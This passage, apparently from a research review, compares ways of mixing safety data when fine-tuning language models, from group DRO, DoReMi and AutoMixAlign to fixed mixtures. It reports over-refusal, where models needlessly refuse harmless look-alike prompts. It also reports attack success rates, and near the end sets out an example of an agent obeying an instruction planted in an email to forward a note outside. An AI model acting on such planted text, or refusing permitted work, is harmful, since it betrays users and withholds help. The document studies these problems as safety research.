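A developer can also pick individual examples at random and adjust only each category's share of the training. This takes less measurement, because it needs one average per category instead of dozens of rollouts per prompt. It also suits a problem with two opposing errors, since each error can have its own category. However, most of the methods come from image classification, pretraining and general instruction tuning, and few of the experiments include safety data.

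### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can score well overall and still fail on a small group of examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They placed the birds on new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds made four groups. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in the group where it did worst.

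They then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), an existing approach that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$, and there are $m$ groups, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \geq 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

The two versions are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The version with weights is easier to train, since the weights can shift a little at a time. Each step makes two changes:

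$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

The update on the left is an exponentiated-gradient step. It multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. The update on the right is an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. An earlier algorithm picked the single worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found unstable.

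Group DRO often made little difference at first. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with or without it. The network had fitted its training data almost perfectly, so the loss was near zero for every group and changing the groups' weights had little effect. The failures appeared only on new images. Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, meaning measures that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly, such as heavily penalising large parameters or stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data. The third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

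| Training | Birds | Faces | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by less than 3 points on each task. Safety fine-tuning could run into the same difficulty, because a model that makes several passes over a small dataset may reach a low loss on every category and still make errors on new prompts. A developer would then do better to set each category's share by the model's errors on prompts held back from training, as Song and colleagues did with their validation questions.

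Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with equal-share mixing, tuning the settings for each method. With equal shares, accuracy on the worst group was 88.0% for birds and 83.3% for faces, close to the 91.4% and 88.9% with group DRO and far above the 63.7% and 47.8% with standard training. For sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy was only 64.8% with equal shares, compared with 66.4% with standard training and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal-share mixing seems to have overemphasised a rare group of sentence pairs at the expense of the others.

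When the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, training with some fixed set of category weights leads to the group DRO solution. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points in which the best solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while training to the minimum with any fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0. But their proof that training converges when the weights are updated along the way also assumes a convex loss, so which approach works better for language models has to be tested by experiment.

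### Why raw loss misleads

Group DRO gives more weight to categories with a high loss, but some categories have a high loss even when a model has learned them well. Refusals tend to be short and similar, so a trained model can predict them closely. Helpful answers vary much more. Suppose that a model's loss is 0.8 on refusals and 2.0 on helpful answers, and that a well-trained reference model reaches 0.4 and 1.9. Weighting by raw loss would direct more training to helpful answers, although the model has little left to learn there. Weighting by excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the reference model's, would direct more training to refusals, because their excess loss is 0.4 compared with 0.1 for helpful answers.

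Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, explain the difference by splitting a model's loss into three parts. If $\theta^*_\Theta$ is the best model of the same type and $\theta^*$ is the best model of any type, then

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{L(\theta) - L(\theta^*_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(\theta^*_\Theta) - L(\theta^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(\theta^*)}_{\text{irreducible error}}.$$

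More training can reduce only the estimation error. The approximation error is probably small for large language models, so subtracting the loss of a very good reference model gives an excess loss that roughly measures how much the model can still improve. Without that subtraction, a worst-group method can keep training on a category that has already reached its minimum loss and undertrain one that could still improve. The correction is only as good as the reference model, and a high excess loss can also come from faulty training targets.

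### Two updates by hand

Take the excess losses of 0.4 for refusals and 0.1 for helpful answers, and start from equal weights with a step size of 1. The new weight on refusals is

$$q_1 = \frac{0.5\,e^{0.4}}{0.5\,e^{0.4} + 0.5\,e^{0.1}} = \frac{0.746}{0.746 + 0.553} \approx 0.57,$$

which leaves 0.43 for helpful answers. Suppose that training then narrows the gap, so that the excess losses are 0.25 and 0.15. The next update gives

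$$q_1 = \frac{0.574\,e^{0.25}}{0.574\,e^{0.25} + 0.426\,e^{0.15}} \approx 0.60.$$

The weight on refusals rises again even though the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1, because the weights accumulate past gaps. From an equal start, the ratio of the two weights after $T$ updates satisfies

$$\ln \frac{q_1}{q_2} = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\text{excess loss}_{1,t} - \text{excess loss}_{2,t}\big),$$

which is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 here. If the gap then closed completely, the weights would stay at 0.60 and 0.40. They would return to equality only after helpful answers had been the worse category by a total of 0.4. A gap of 0.3 that lasted for ten updates would put 95% of the weight on refusals.

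The proportional rule sets shares by the latest errors alone. It would give refusals 80% after the first measurement, 62.5% after the second, and 50% once the gap closed. The exponentiated update changes the shares less at first and is less sensitive to one noisy measurement, but because it also uses earlier errors, it can keep favouring refusals after the model has begun to refuse too much.

The same update works with error rates in place of losses, if the developer chooses a suitable step size. With 12% harmful compliance and 4% over-refusal, a step size of 1 changes equal shares to only 52% and 48%, while a step size of 10 changes them to 69% and 31%.

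### DoReMi and its swings

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) combined group DRO with excess loss to choose a pretraining mixture whose categories were sources of text, such as web pages, Wikipedia and code. They first trained a small reference model on a starting mixture. They then trained a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, updating the weights at every step based on the proxy's excess loss over the reference model. They set negative excess losses to zero and blended the weights with a uniform distribution, which counted for 0.1%. Finally, they averaged the weights over the whole run and trained a much larger model on that fixed mixture.

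The method used models of 280 million parameters to set the mixture for a model of 8 billion. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, the large model's average accuracy was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached that mixture's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. The share of one set of web pages rose from 11% to 61%, yet predictions improved on all 22 sources, including those whose share fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and the most unpredictable sources both need few examples, while training on the sources in between also improves predictions on the rest.

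The DoReMi paper also tested whether excess loss was necessary. Mixtures based only on the proxy's raw loss, or only on how low the reference model's loss was on each source, did not achieve the same gains. On another dataset, one round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as the baseline of equal shares. A second round, which started from the first round's weights, matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

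However, the chosen mixture depends heavily on the proxy model. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, a different collection of web text gained the most weight. That proxy predicted text less well than a standard model of its size on every source. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on its mixture still beat the one trained on the default mixture on every source, so quite different mixtures can apparently improve on the same baseline.

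*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DoReMi's weights swing widely throughout training, whereas Xie and colleagues had described most of the movement as occurring early in a run. Pretraining usually uses each piece of text only once, so every update relies on the noisy losses of a new batch. Yuan and colleagues promote a rival method, which estimates a probability distribution over mixtures, but the problem they describe follows directly from how DoReMi's update works.

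The averaged weights still performed well. In Yuan and colleagues' main comparison, a model trained on DoReMi's mixture scored 47.94% on average across 13 tests, against 45.75% for human-chosen weights and 48.50% for the rival method. DoReMi needed about 87 times as much computation as the rival method to find its mixture. A model trained only on the web pages that DoReMi favoured scored 47.83%. Using more web text may therefore explain much of DoReMi's advantage over the human-chosen weights.

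DoReMi trains its large model on a fixed average of the mixture weights, which protects the model from their swings. A safety method that adjusts the mixture while training the final model lacks this protection. Several unrepresentative batches in a row could make it train heavily on refusals for a while, then heavily on helpful answers.

### How AutoMixAlign balances tasks

Corrado and colleagues adjust the category weights while training the final model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely, compared with the start of training, to produce the preferred response rather than the rejected one.

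AutoMixAlign first trains a separate specialist model on each task's dataset and records the specialist's loss on every example. It then trains one generalist model to match all the specialists. For $k$ tasks with datasets $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_k$ and specialists $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{i} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i} \max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i, z),\, 0\},$$

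where $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss on an example $z$. The inner maximum clips the excess loss at zero. Once the generalist does as well as the specialist on an example, that example stops affecting the training, so the model does not keep optimising what it has already learned. DoReMi clips the excess loss only when it updates the weights, whereas AutoMixAlign also clips it when it updates the model.

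The method has two forms. The reweighting form samples every task equally and adjusts the loss weights with the exponentiated update. The resampling form adjusts the sampling shares instead, using an update from EXP3. EXP3 is an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when only the results of the chosen options can be observed. It divides each observed loss by the probability of choosing that option, which makes up for trying some options less often.

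In the published procedure, this division also affects where the weights settle. When a batch contains every task, the weights stop changing once excess loss divided by weight is the same for all tasks, so that the weights are proportional to excess loss. The resampling form should therefore settle near the proportional rule, while the plain exponentiated update keeps changing the weights as long as excess loss differs between tasks.

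Both forms also split 10% of the total weight equally among the tasks, so with three tasks, each keeps a weight of at least 3.3%. This minimum matters most for resampling, because a task that disappeared from the batches would provide no new losses to show that the model was getting worse at it.

Reweighting can waste training when the tasks differ greatly in size. Corrado and colleagues tested this with one task of 10,000 safety examples and ten copies of a 250-example coding set, each counted as a separate task. Reweighting drew equally from all 11 tasks, so the model trained on only about 1,136 safety examples in one pass, and at most 90% of its responses were non-toxic. Resampling soon drew far more safety examples, and the non-toxic share reached almost 100%. Both methods need about twice as many model updates as ordinary DPO because the specialists have to be trained first.

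### Comparison with both kinds of uniform mixing

Corrado and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three combinations of tasks. They compared AutoMixAlign with equal-share mixing and with size-proportional mixing, which they call standard optimisation. The table gives the average score across the tests for each combination.

| Training | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
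|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Size-proportional mixing | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal-share mixing | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

With all three tasks, the reweighting form beat equal shares by 9.42 points and size-proportional mixing by 3.43. Nearly all of its lead over equal shares came from coding. On MBPP, a test of short programs, the original model scored 49.90, equal-share mixing 27.70 and the reweighting form 54.32. On harmlessness, the reweighting form scored 95.91 and equal shares 99.99.

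The combination of only helpfulness and harmlessness is the closest to the safety problem. There, the two forms beat equal shares by 0.29 and 0.60 points, which is nearly a tie, and beat size-proportional mixing by more than 4 points. Neither kind of uniform mixing is consistently the stronger baseline across the three combinations.

Corrado and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are the averages for all three tasks:

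| Version | Resampling | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weights, clipped loss | 53.18 | 54.38 |
| Equal weights throughout, clipped loss | 52.05 | 52.61 |
| Fixed average of the moving weights, clipped loss | 50.70 | 54.09 |
| Moving weights, unclipped loss | 51.42 | 52.61 |

Clipping alone, with equal weights, raises the average from 44.96 to more than 52. Adjusting the weights during training, without clipping, raises it to 51.42 or 52.61. The two changes seem to prevent much of the same overtraining on the coding data. In the unclipped resampling run, the generalist's loss on that data fell below the specialist's within half a pass, and the generalist's MBPP score ended below the original model's.

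Once the loss is clipped, adjusting the weights adds only 1.13 points in the resampling form and 1.77 in the reweighting form. Chance could account for a good part of these gains, because Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model for each method and combination. With equal weights throughout, the two forms are almost the same procedure, yet their averages differ by 0.56 points. Their scores on AlpacaEval, a helpfulness test, are 13.90 and 9.69. The results are better evidence for stopping once a task is learned than for constantly adjusting the weights, and other experiments have found that simple balancing can do as well as adjusting them.

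A more basic limitation for safety training is that the harmlessness score does not penalize refusals. It comes entirely from ToxiGen, a test of hate speech, and gives the percentage of responses that are not toxic, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100. The harmlessness specialist scored 100, while its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 35.30 to 29.02. The helpfulness tests might reveal a model that refuses ordinary requests, but none of the tests measured over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

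The specialists could also introduce over-refusal. A specialist trained only on harmful prompts can reach a very low loss by learning to refuse everything. A generalist that must also answer benign prompts may never match that loss, so its excess loss would stay high and the method would keep adding weight to refusals. One remedy would be to train a single specialist on harmful and look-alike benign prompts together. Corrado and colleagues mentioned combining two tasks like this but did not try it.

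### Following progress instead of error

Xu and colleagues' warning that more examples may not reduce an error applies to these methods too. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMIXSFT*, instead set each dataset's share by how much the model is currently learning from it. At regular intervals, the method takes a batch $B_k$ from each dataset $k$, makes one trial training step, and measures the relative fall in loss:

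$$r_k = \frac{1}{|B_k|} \sum_{x \in B_k} \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{before}}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{after}}(x)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{before}}(x)}.$$

A progress-based method takes a trial training step, measures how much the loss on each category falls, and then undoes the step. If the loss on refusals stayed at 0.8 after the trial step while the loss on helpful answers fell from 2.0 to 1.9, this method would give helpful answers a larger share of the data. An excess-loss method would continue to give refusals the larger share if their loss were further above its reference level. Setting shares by progress avoids wasting data on a category that cannot improve, but it could also leave too little data for correcting a dangerous failure that improves slowly.

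The method rescales the results so that the dataset with the most progress scores 1 and the one with the least scores 0. It keeps a running average $Q_k$ of these scores and sets the probability of drawing from each of the $K$ datasets to

$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_k^{(0)} e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)} e^{\beta Q_j}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

Here $p_k^{(0)}$ is the dataset's original share of the collection, $\beta$ controls how strongly progress changes that share, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of draws split equally among the datasets. Shin and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.3$, so with 16 datasets each one keeps at least 1.9% of the draws. The running average limits the effect of a single noisy batch, which matters because the rescaling stretches even tiny differences in progress to the full range from 0 to 1.

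They tested the method on two public collections of fine-tuning data, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks and three runs:

| Collection and model | Equal-share mixing | Size-proportional mixing | DYNAMIXSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 1B | 24.84 | 26.67 | 27.70 |
| Tülu 2, 8B | 46.68 | 50.00 | 52.57 |
| Tülu 3, 1B | 28.67 | 31.42 | 33.07 |
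| Tülu 3, 8B | 56.72 | 61.55 | 63.11 |

The gains over size-proportional mixing are small but consistent, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.25. Shin and colleagues estimate that the method adds about 12.7% more computation, counting only the forward passes that measure the loss. A separate trial step for each dataset would add more.

In this experiment, adjusting the weights by progress helped only when they stayed anchored to the original shares. Without the anchor, the 1B model's average on Tülu 2 fell from 27.7 to 25.9, below ordinary size-proportional mixing. Starting the weights at the original shares and then letting them move freely gave 26.3, also below size-proportional mixing.

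Such an anchor is useful only if the original shares are sensible. Shin and colleagues assume that a dataset's size reflects its intended role in the collection. This may not hold for synthetic safety data, since one kind of example can be much easier to generate than another. With 9,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 look-alike benign prompts, the formula would still give harmful prompts 78% of the draws when the model makes equal progress on both. None of the ten benchmarks measures refusals or harmful compliance, so the experiments would not have revealed any resulting over-refusal.

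## The case for a fixed, broad mixture

Supporters of a fixed mixture would not adjust the shares at all, even with an anchor to their original values. They argue that measured errors are an incomplete and noisy guide to the requests a model will face.

### Coverage as insurance

A safety test covers the kinds of request its designers thought of, and users will send others. A fixed mixture keeps training the model on every category, including those where the latest test found nothing wrong.

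A simplified case shows when this favours equal shares. Suppose that a developer has $B$ examples to divide among $K$ categories, and that training on $n_k$ examples leaves an error rate of $c_k/n_k$ in category $k$, where $c_k$ is the category's difficulty. The developer doesn't know which category future requests will come from, and so tries to limit the worst error:

$$\min_{n_1,\dots,n_K} \; \max_k \; \frac{c_k}{n_k} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k n_k = B.$$

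At the optimum every category has the same error, since otherwise moving a few examples to the worst category would lower the highest error. This gives $n_k = B\,c_k/\sum_j c_j$. Equal shares, $B/K$, are the safest choice if any category might turn out to be the hardest, but categories the developer knows are harder should get more. The coverage argument is therefore weaker when the developer knows more about difficulty, and supporters of error-directed selection would say that measured errors supply that knowledge.

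A model's errors may not supply enough variety for safety training if the test used to find them is too narrow. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned early open models on general instructions plus a small number of safety examples. They wrote the harmful prompts both as questions ("How do I break into a house?") and as instructions to write a guide on the same subject. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. Training on an equal mix of the two also gave safer responses than training on questions alone.

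In the same paper, a model trained without safety examples usually answered safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but often complied when told to write an argument for that claim. A developer who tested only the first kind of prompt would have measured few errors, and the proportional rule would have assigned that topic very little training.

Splitting 20% of each batch equally among the categories gives error-directed methods some of this protection. But with ten categories and a batch of 1,000, this guarantees each category only 20 examples, compared with 100 when the whole batch is split equally. Neither approach covers a category that nobody thought to include.

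### Wrong labels and chance errors

A second argument is that labelling mistakes are overrepresented among a model's apparent failures. Suppose a pool has 10,000 prompts, each labelled harmful or benign, and 200 of the labels are wrong. A model that responds correctly to 95% of prompts will fail on 490 of the 9,800 prompts with correct labels. It will also appear to fail on 190 of the 200 with wrong labels, because its correct responses contradict those labels. Labelling mistakes make up 2% of the pool but 28% of the 680 apparent failures.

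In general, if a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong and the model treats a fraction $a$ of prompts correctly, the share of labelling mistakes among its apparent failures is

$$\frac{\eta a}{\eta a + (1-\eta)(1-a)}.$$

As the model improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent failures. If 2% of labels are wrong and the model is 99% accurate, that share reaches 67%, so a method that trains on failures would mostly teach the model to repeat the annotators' mistakes. With random selection, only 2% of the training examples would have wrong labels. This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If both misread the same prompts, fewer of the wrong labels would appear as failures.

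Such prompts do occur in safety data. One of Bianchi and colleagues' test sets contains 100 supposedly harmful questions, but they note that a few are not clearly harmful, such as "Why does Breaking Bad suck?", which is about a television series. A model that answers this question appears to have failed. An automatic loop might then generate similar questions with refusals as targets, and so cause over-refusal. Ilin and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by discarding the examples with the highest loss, but that also removes difficult examples with correct labels.

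Chance alone can also mislead a developer. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% in each of ten categories, and the developer tests 200 prompts per category. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be around 7.4% and 2.6%. The proportional rule would then give one category nearly three times as many examples as another that is equally difficult. With 2,000 prompts per category, the ratio would fall to about 1.35. Chance differences in measured error rates do not affect a fixed mixture.

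A fixed mixture is also easier to reproduce, because another team can repeat it from a list of datasets and proportions. To repeat an adaptive mixture, they would also need the judges, the sampled rollouts and every intermediate model. If a new version of a model refuses more than the last one, a developer who kept the mixture constant can rule out a change in mixture as the cause.

### Evidence from classifiers

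Some research on classification suggests that elaborate weighting often achieves less than its users expect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and reduced the weight of one class's loss by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

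On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, the figure was 78%. The comparison slightly favors the first group, because each of its labels was a majority vote over nine runs.

The likely explanation comes from linear models. Once such a model separates the two classes perfectly, further training moves its boundary toward the position with the widest margin between them. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on how they are weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Penalising large parameters restored some of the example weights' influence, which fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needs strong regularisation.

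Removing examples from one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect. The result is therefore evidence against reweighting examples, but not against selecting or generating them. It also gives no reason to prefer equal weights to adaptive ones, since the influence of both would fade.

The effect may matter little in safety fine-tuning, which usually stops long before 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to stabilize, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

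A direct comparison of simple and elaborate methods comes from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They used the three tasks from Sagawa and colleagues' study and added a fourth, detecting toxic online comments. For each method and task they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the first model's mistakes several times. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

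| Training | Faces | Birds | Sentence pairs | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Equal shares for each class | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Equal shares for each group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
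| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Just Train Twice is the closest of these to error-directed selection of individual examples. It barely improved on standard training, and balancing the classes did better on average without using errors. Group DRO had the highest average, but only because of its results on the sentence-pair task. On the other three tasks it averaged 81.3%, the same as giving each group an equal share and slightly below the 82.2% from cutting the groups to equal size. Cutting the groups also made training about seven times faster than with group DRO.

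Balancing fails on the sentence pairs. The groups with negative words such as "never" make up only 7% of the pairs, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves about 4% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding so much data does more harm than the mild bias it removes. A safety developer with one very rare category would face the same problem.

For their text tasks, both studies used BERT, a language model that assigns labels instead of writing answers. AutoMixAlign nearly tied with an equal mixture on helpfulness and harmlessness. That comparison is closer to safety training, and it also supports a fixed mixture.

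### Small fixed shares of safety data

In their main experiment, Bianchi and colleagues added varying numbers of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000, to 20,000 general instructions and trained for four epochs. Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 2% to 5% of the total, made its responses much less harmful, while scores on general tests hardly changed.

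When trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the total, the model needlessly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. Their experiment shows that a small, fixed share of safety data can make a model much safer, and that a fixed share can also be set too high. It compared only fixed amounts, so it cannot show whether adjusting the amount during training would have worked better.

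*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* asked which safety examples to include. Besides choosing refusals, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tested equal shares for each category of harm, and a version that picked the most typical examples in each category. All the examples came from a pool based on Bianchi and colleagues' data. The table gives the ASR of a Llama 2 model by the number of safety examples added to 20,000 general ones:

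| Choice of safety examples | 50 | 150 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 27.4% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Equal shares for each harm category | 49.5% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Equal shares, refusals only | 46.9% | 20.4% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Most typical in each category | 48.1% | 23.9% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

Equal shares gave a slightly lower ASR than random selection at these sizes and usually varied less between runs, as expected from the insurance argument. By 1,000 examples the differences were small. Picking the most typical examples did worse than random selection at 500 and 1,000 examples, which suggests that variety within a category matters too, although that method had only one run at each size. Every option in the table is a fixed sample. The refusals-only version also leaves out harmless prompts with helpful answers, which would teach a model when not to refuse.

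In a more recent OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added synthetic conversations to an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture, so that they made up 5% of the total. Training on these conversations rewarded 15 "beneficial traits", such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across 12 domains that included health, law and engineering. The control model was trained on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computation.

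The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Many of the evaluations concerned deception, cheating on tasks or medical advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues believe, based on sample responses and detailed scores, that the gains reflect better judgment and not merely more hedging or refusal.

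The improvement came only partly from the choice of data. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original rewards, but none did when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The experiment supports using a small, fixed share of well-chosen data with suitable rewards. However, the researchers compared a 5% share only with no such data, and they did not test a share that changes with the model's errors.

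Another of their results weakens the coverage argument. A model given added data only from health conversations outperformed the control on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. If good behaviour transfers this widely, a mixture may not need to cover every category. But training on Bianchi and colleagues' questions transferred poorly even to instructions on the same topics, which suggests the opposite. The two studies differ in model, training method and the behaviour they taught, so it is hard to say which result would hold for refusals in a current model.

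### When the hardest examples do the most damage

The case for training on failures treats a large gradient as an opportunity to learn. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that large gradients can also erase earlier safety training. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of about 15,000 harmless instructions, chosen in three ways: at random, by the largest gradients, or by the gradients closest to the median. The ASR on direct harmful requests was as follows:

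| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were typically tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which the model would have answered at length. This mismatch in format, rather than wrong labels, made their gradients large. Bach and colleagues propose that training on these examples pulls a model back toward its behaviour before safety training. They support this with the finding that the resulting models' predictions were closer to those of the original pretrained model.

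Limiting the size of each training step did not solve the problem. In a longer experiment with four tasks in sequence, it lowered Qwen's average ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while training on examples near the median lowered it to 10.2%.

The direction of a gradient matters as well as its size. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns that an example with a moderate gradient can be very destructive if it pushes directly against a model's general knowledge. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that selected 100 harmless examples with gradients similar to those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

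These results suggest a risk in using a model's errors to correct over-refusal. The natural training data would be harmless prompts that the model refuses, paired with helpful answers. Such examples have large gradients and push the model away from refusing, so they might weaken its refusals of harmful prompts more than randomly chosen benign examples would. This is an inference, since Bach and colleagues used general tasks rather than prompts chosen because the model had refused them.

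Their results do not favour a fixed mixture either. Their recommended method calculates the current model's gradients for each batch and keeps the examples near the median, so it adapts to the model throughout training. In the four-task experiment, it produced a lower average ASR than random selection on all three models tested, but used 51% more computation. This suggests using information from the model to avoid extreme examples, instead of seeking them out or ignoring the model. The evaluations did not measure over-refusal, so the lower ASR could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse.

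### Someone still chooses the proportions

Critics of fixed mixtures reply that somebody has to choose the proportions, usually after looking at errors. Bianchi and colleagues settled on 500 to 1,000 examples after testing six amounts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tested four types of example before concentrating on refusals. OpenAI's researchers are a partial exception, because they based their traits on recurring concerns in alignment research rather than on the failures of the model they were training.

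Even simple balancing depends on measured errors. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the worst group in a validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points for the method that gave each group an equal share and by 10.4 points for the method that cut groups to equal size. A developer with a fixed safety mixture would likewise need to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal separately to decide when to stop training.

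The disagreement is therefore about how often to revise the mixture. A single decision based on a large, carefully checked test is less affected by noise than an automatic update in every round. But proportions that suit one model may not suit another, as the different refusal rates of ALLaM and Fanar on the same mixture suggest. A fixed mixture with too many refusal examples will also keep causing over-refusal until someone changes it.

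As a compromise, a developer could leave the proportions alone until the error rates of two categories differ by more than chance would explain. With 200 test prompts per category and error rates near 5%, the difference would have to be about 4 percentage points. This threshold filters out sampling noise but not systematic labelling mistakes, which testing more prompts would not remove.

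## The case for using errors only after verified correction

Supporters of verified correction would check every example built from an error for labelling mistakes before the model trains on it. In their view, an error shows where a model needs training but not what it should have done instead.

In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, 190 of the 680 apparent failures came from wrong labels. If a check removes 80% of those and mistakenly removes 10% of the 490 genuine failures, 38 wrong labels and 441 genuine failures remain. The share of training examples with wrong labels then falls from 28% to 8%. This works only if the check is independent of the labels. If a harmless question is labeled "harmful", a check that relies on the label will count a refusal as correct.

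### Imitation, avoidance and repair

A developer can train a model to produce a failed answer (imitation), to produce it less often (avoidance), or to produce a corrected version of it (repair). To see how these differ, suppose an agent has to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email also contains a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address. Suppose the agent follows the planted instruction 50% of the time, refuses the whole task 40% of the time, and does the task safely the other 10%.

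If $p_j$ is the probability of response $j$ and $z_j$ is its logit, a training step of size 1 that makes response $y$ more likely changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_j = \mathbf{1}[j = y] - p_j,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the response being trained and 0 for the others. A step that makes $y$ less likely reverses the signs. One step then has these effects:

| Training step | Follows planted instruction | Refuses the task | Does the task safely |
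|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
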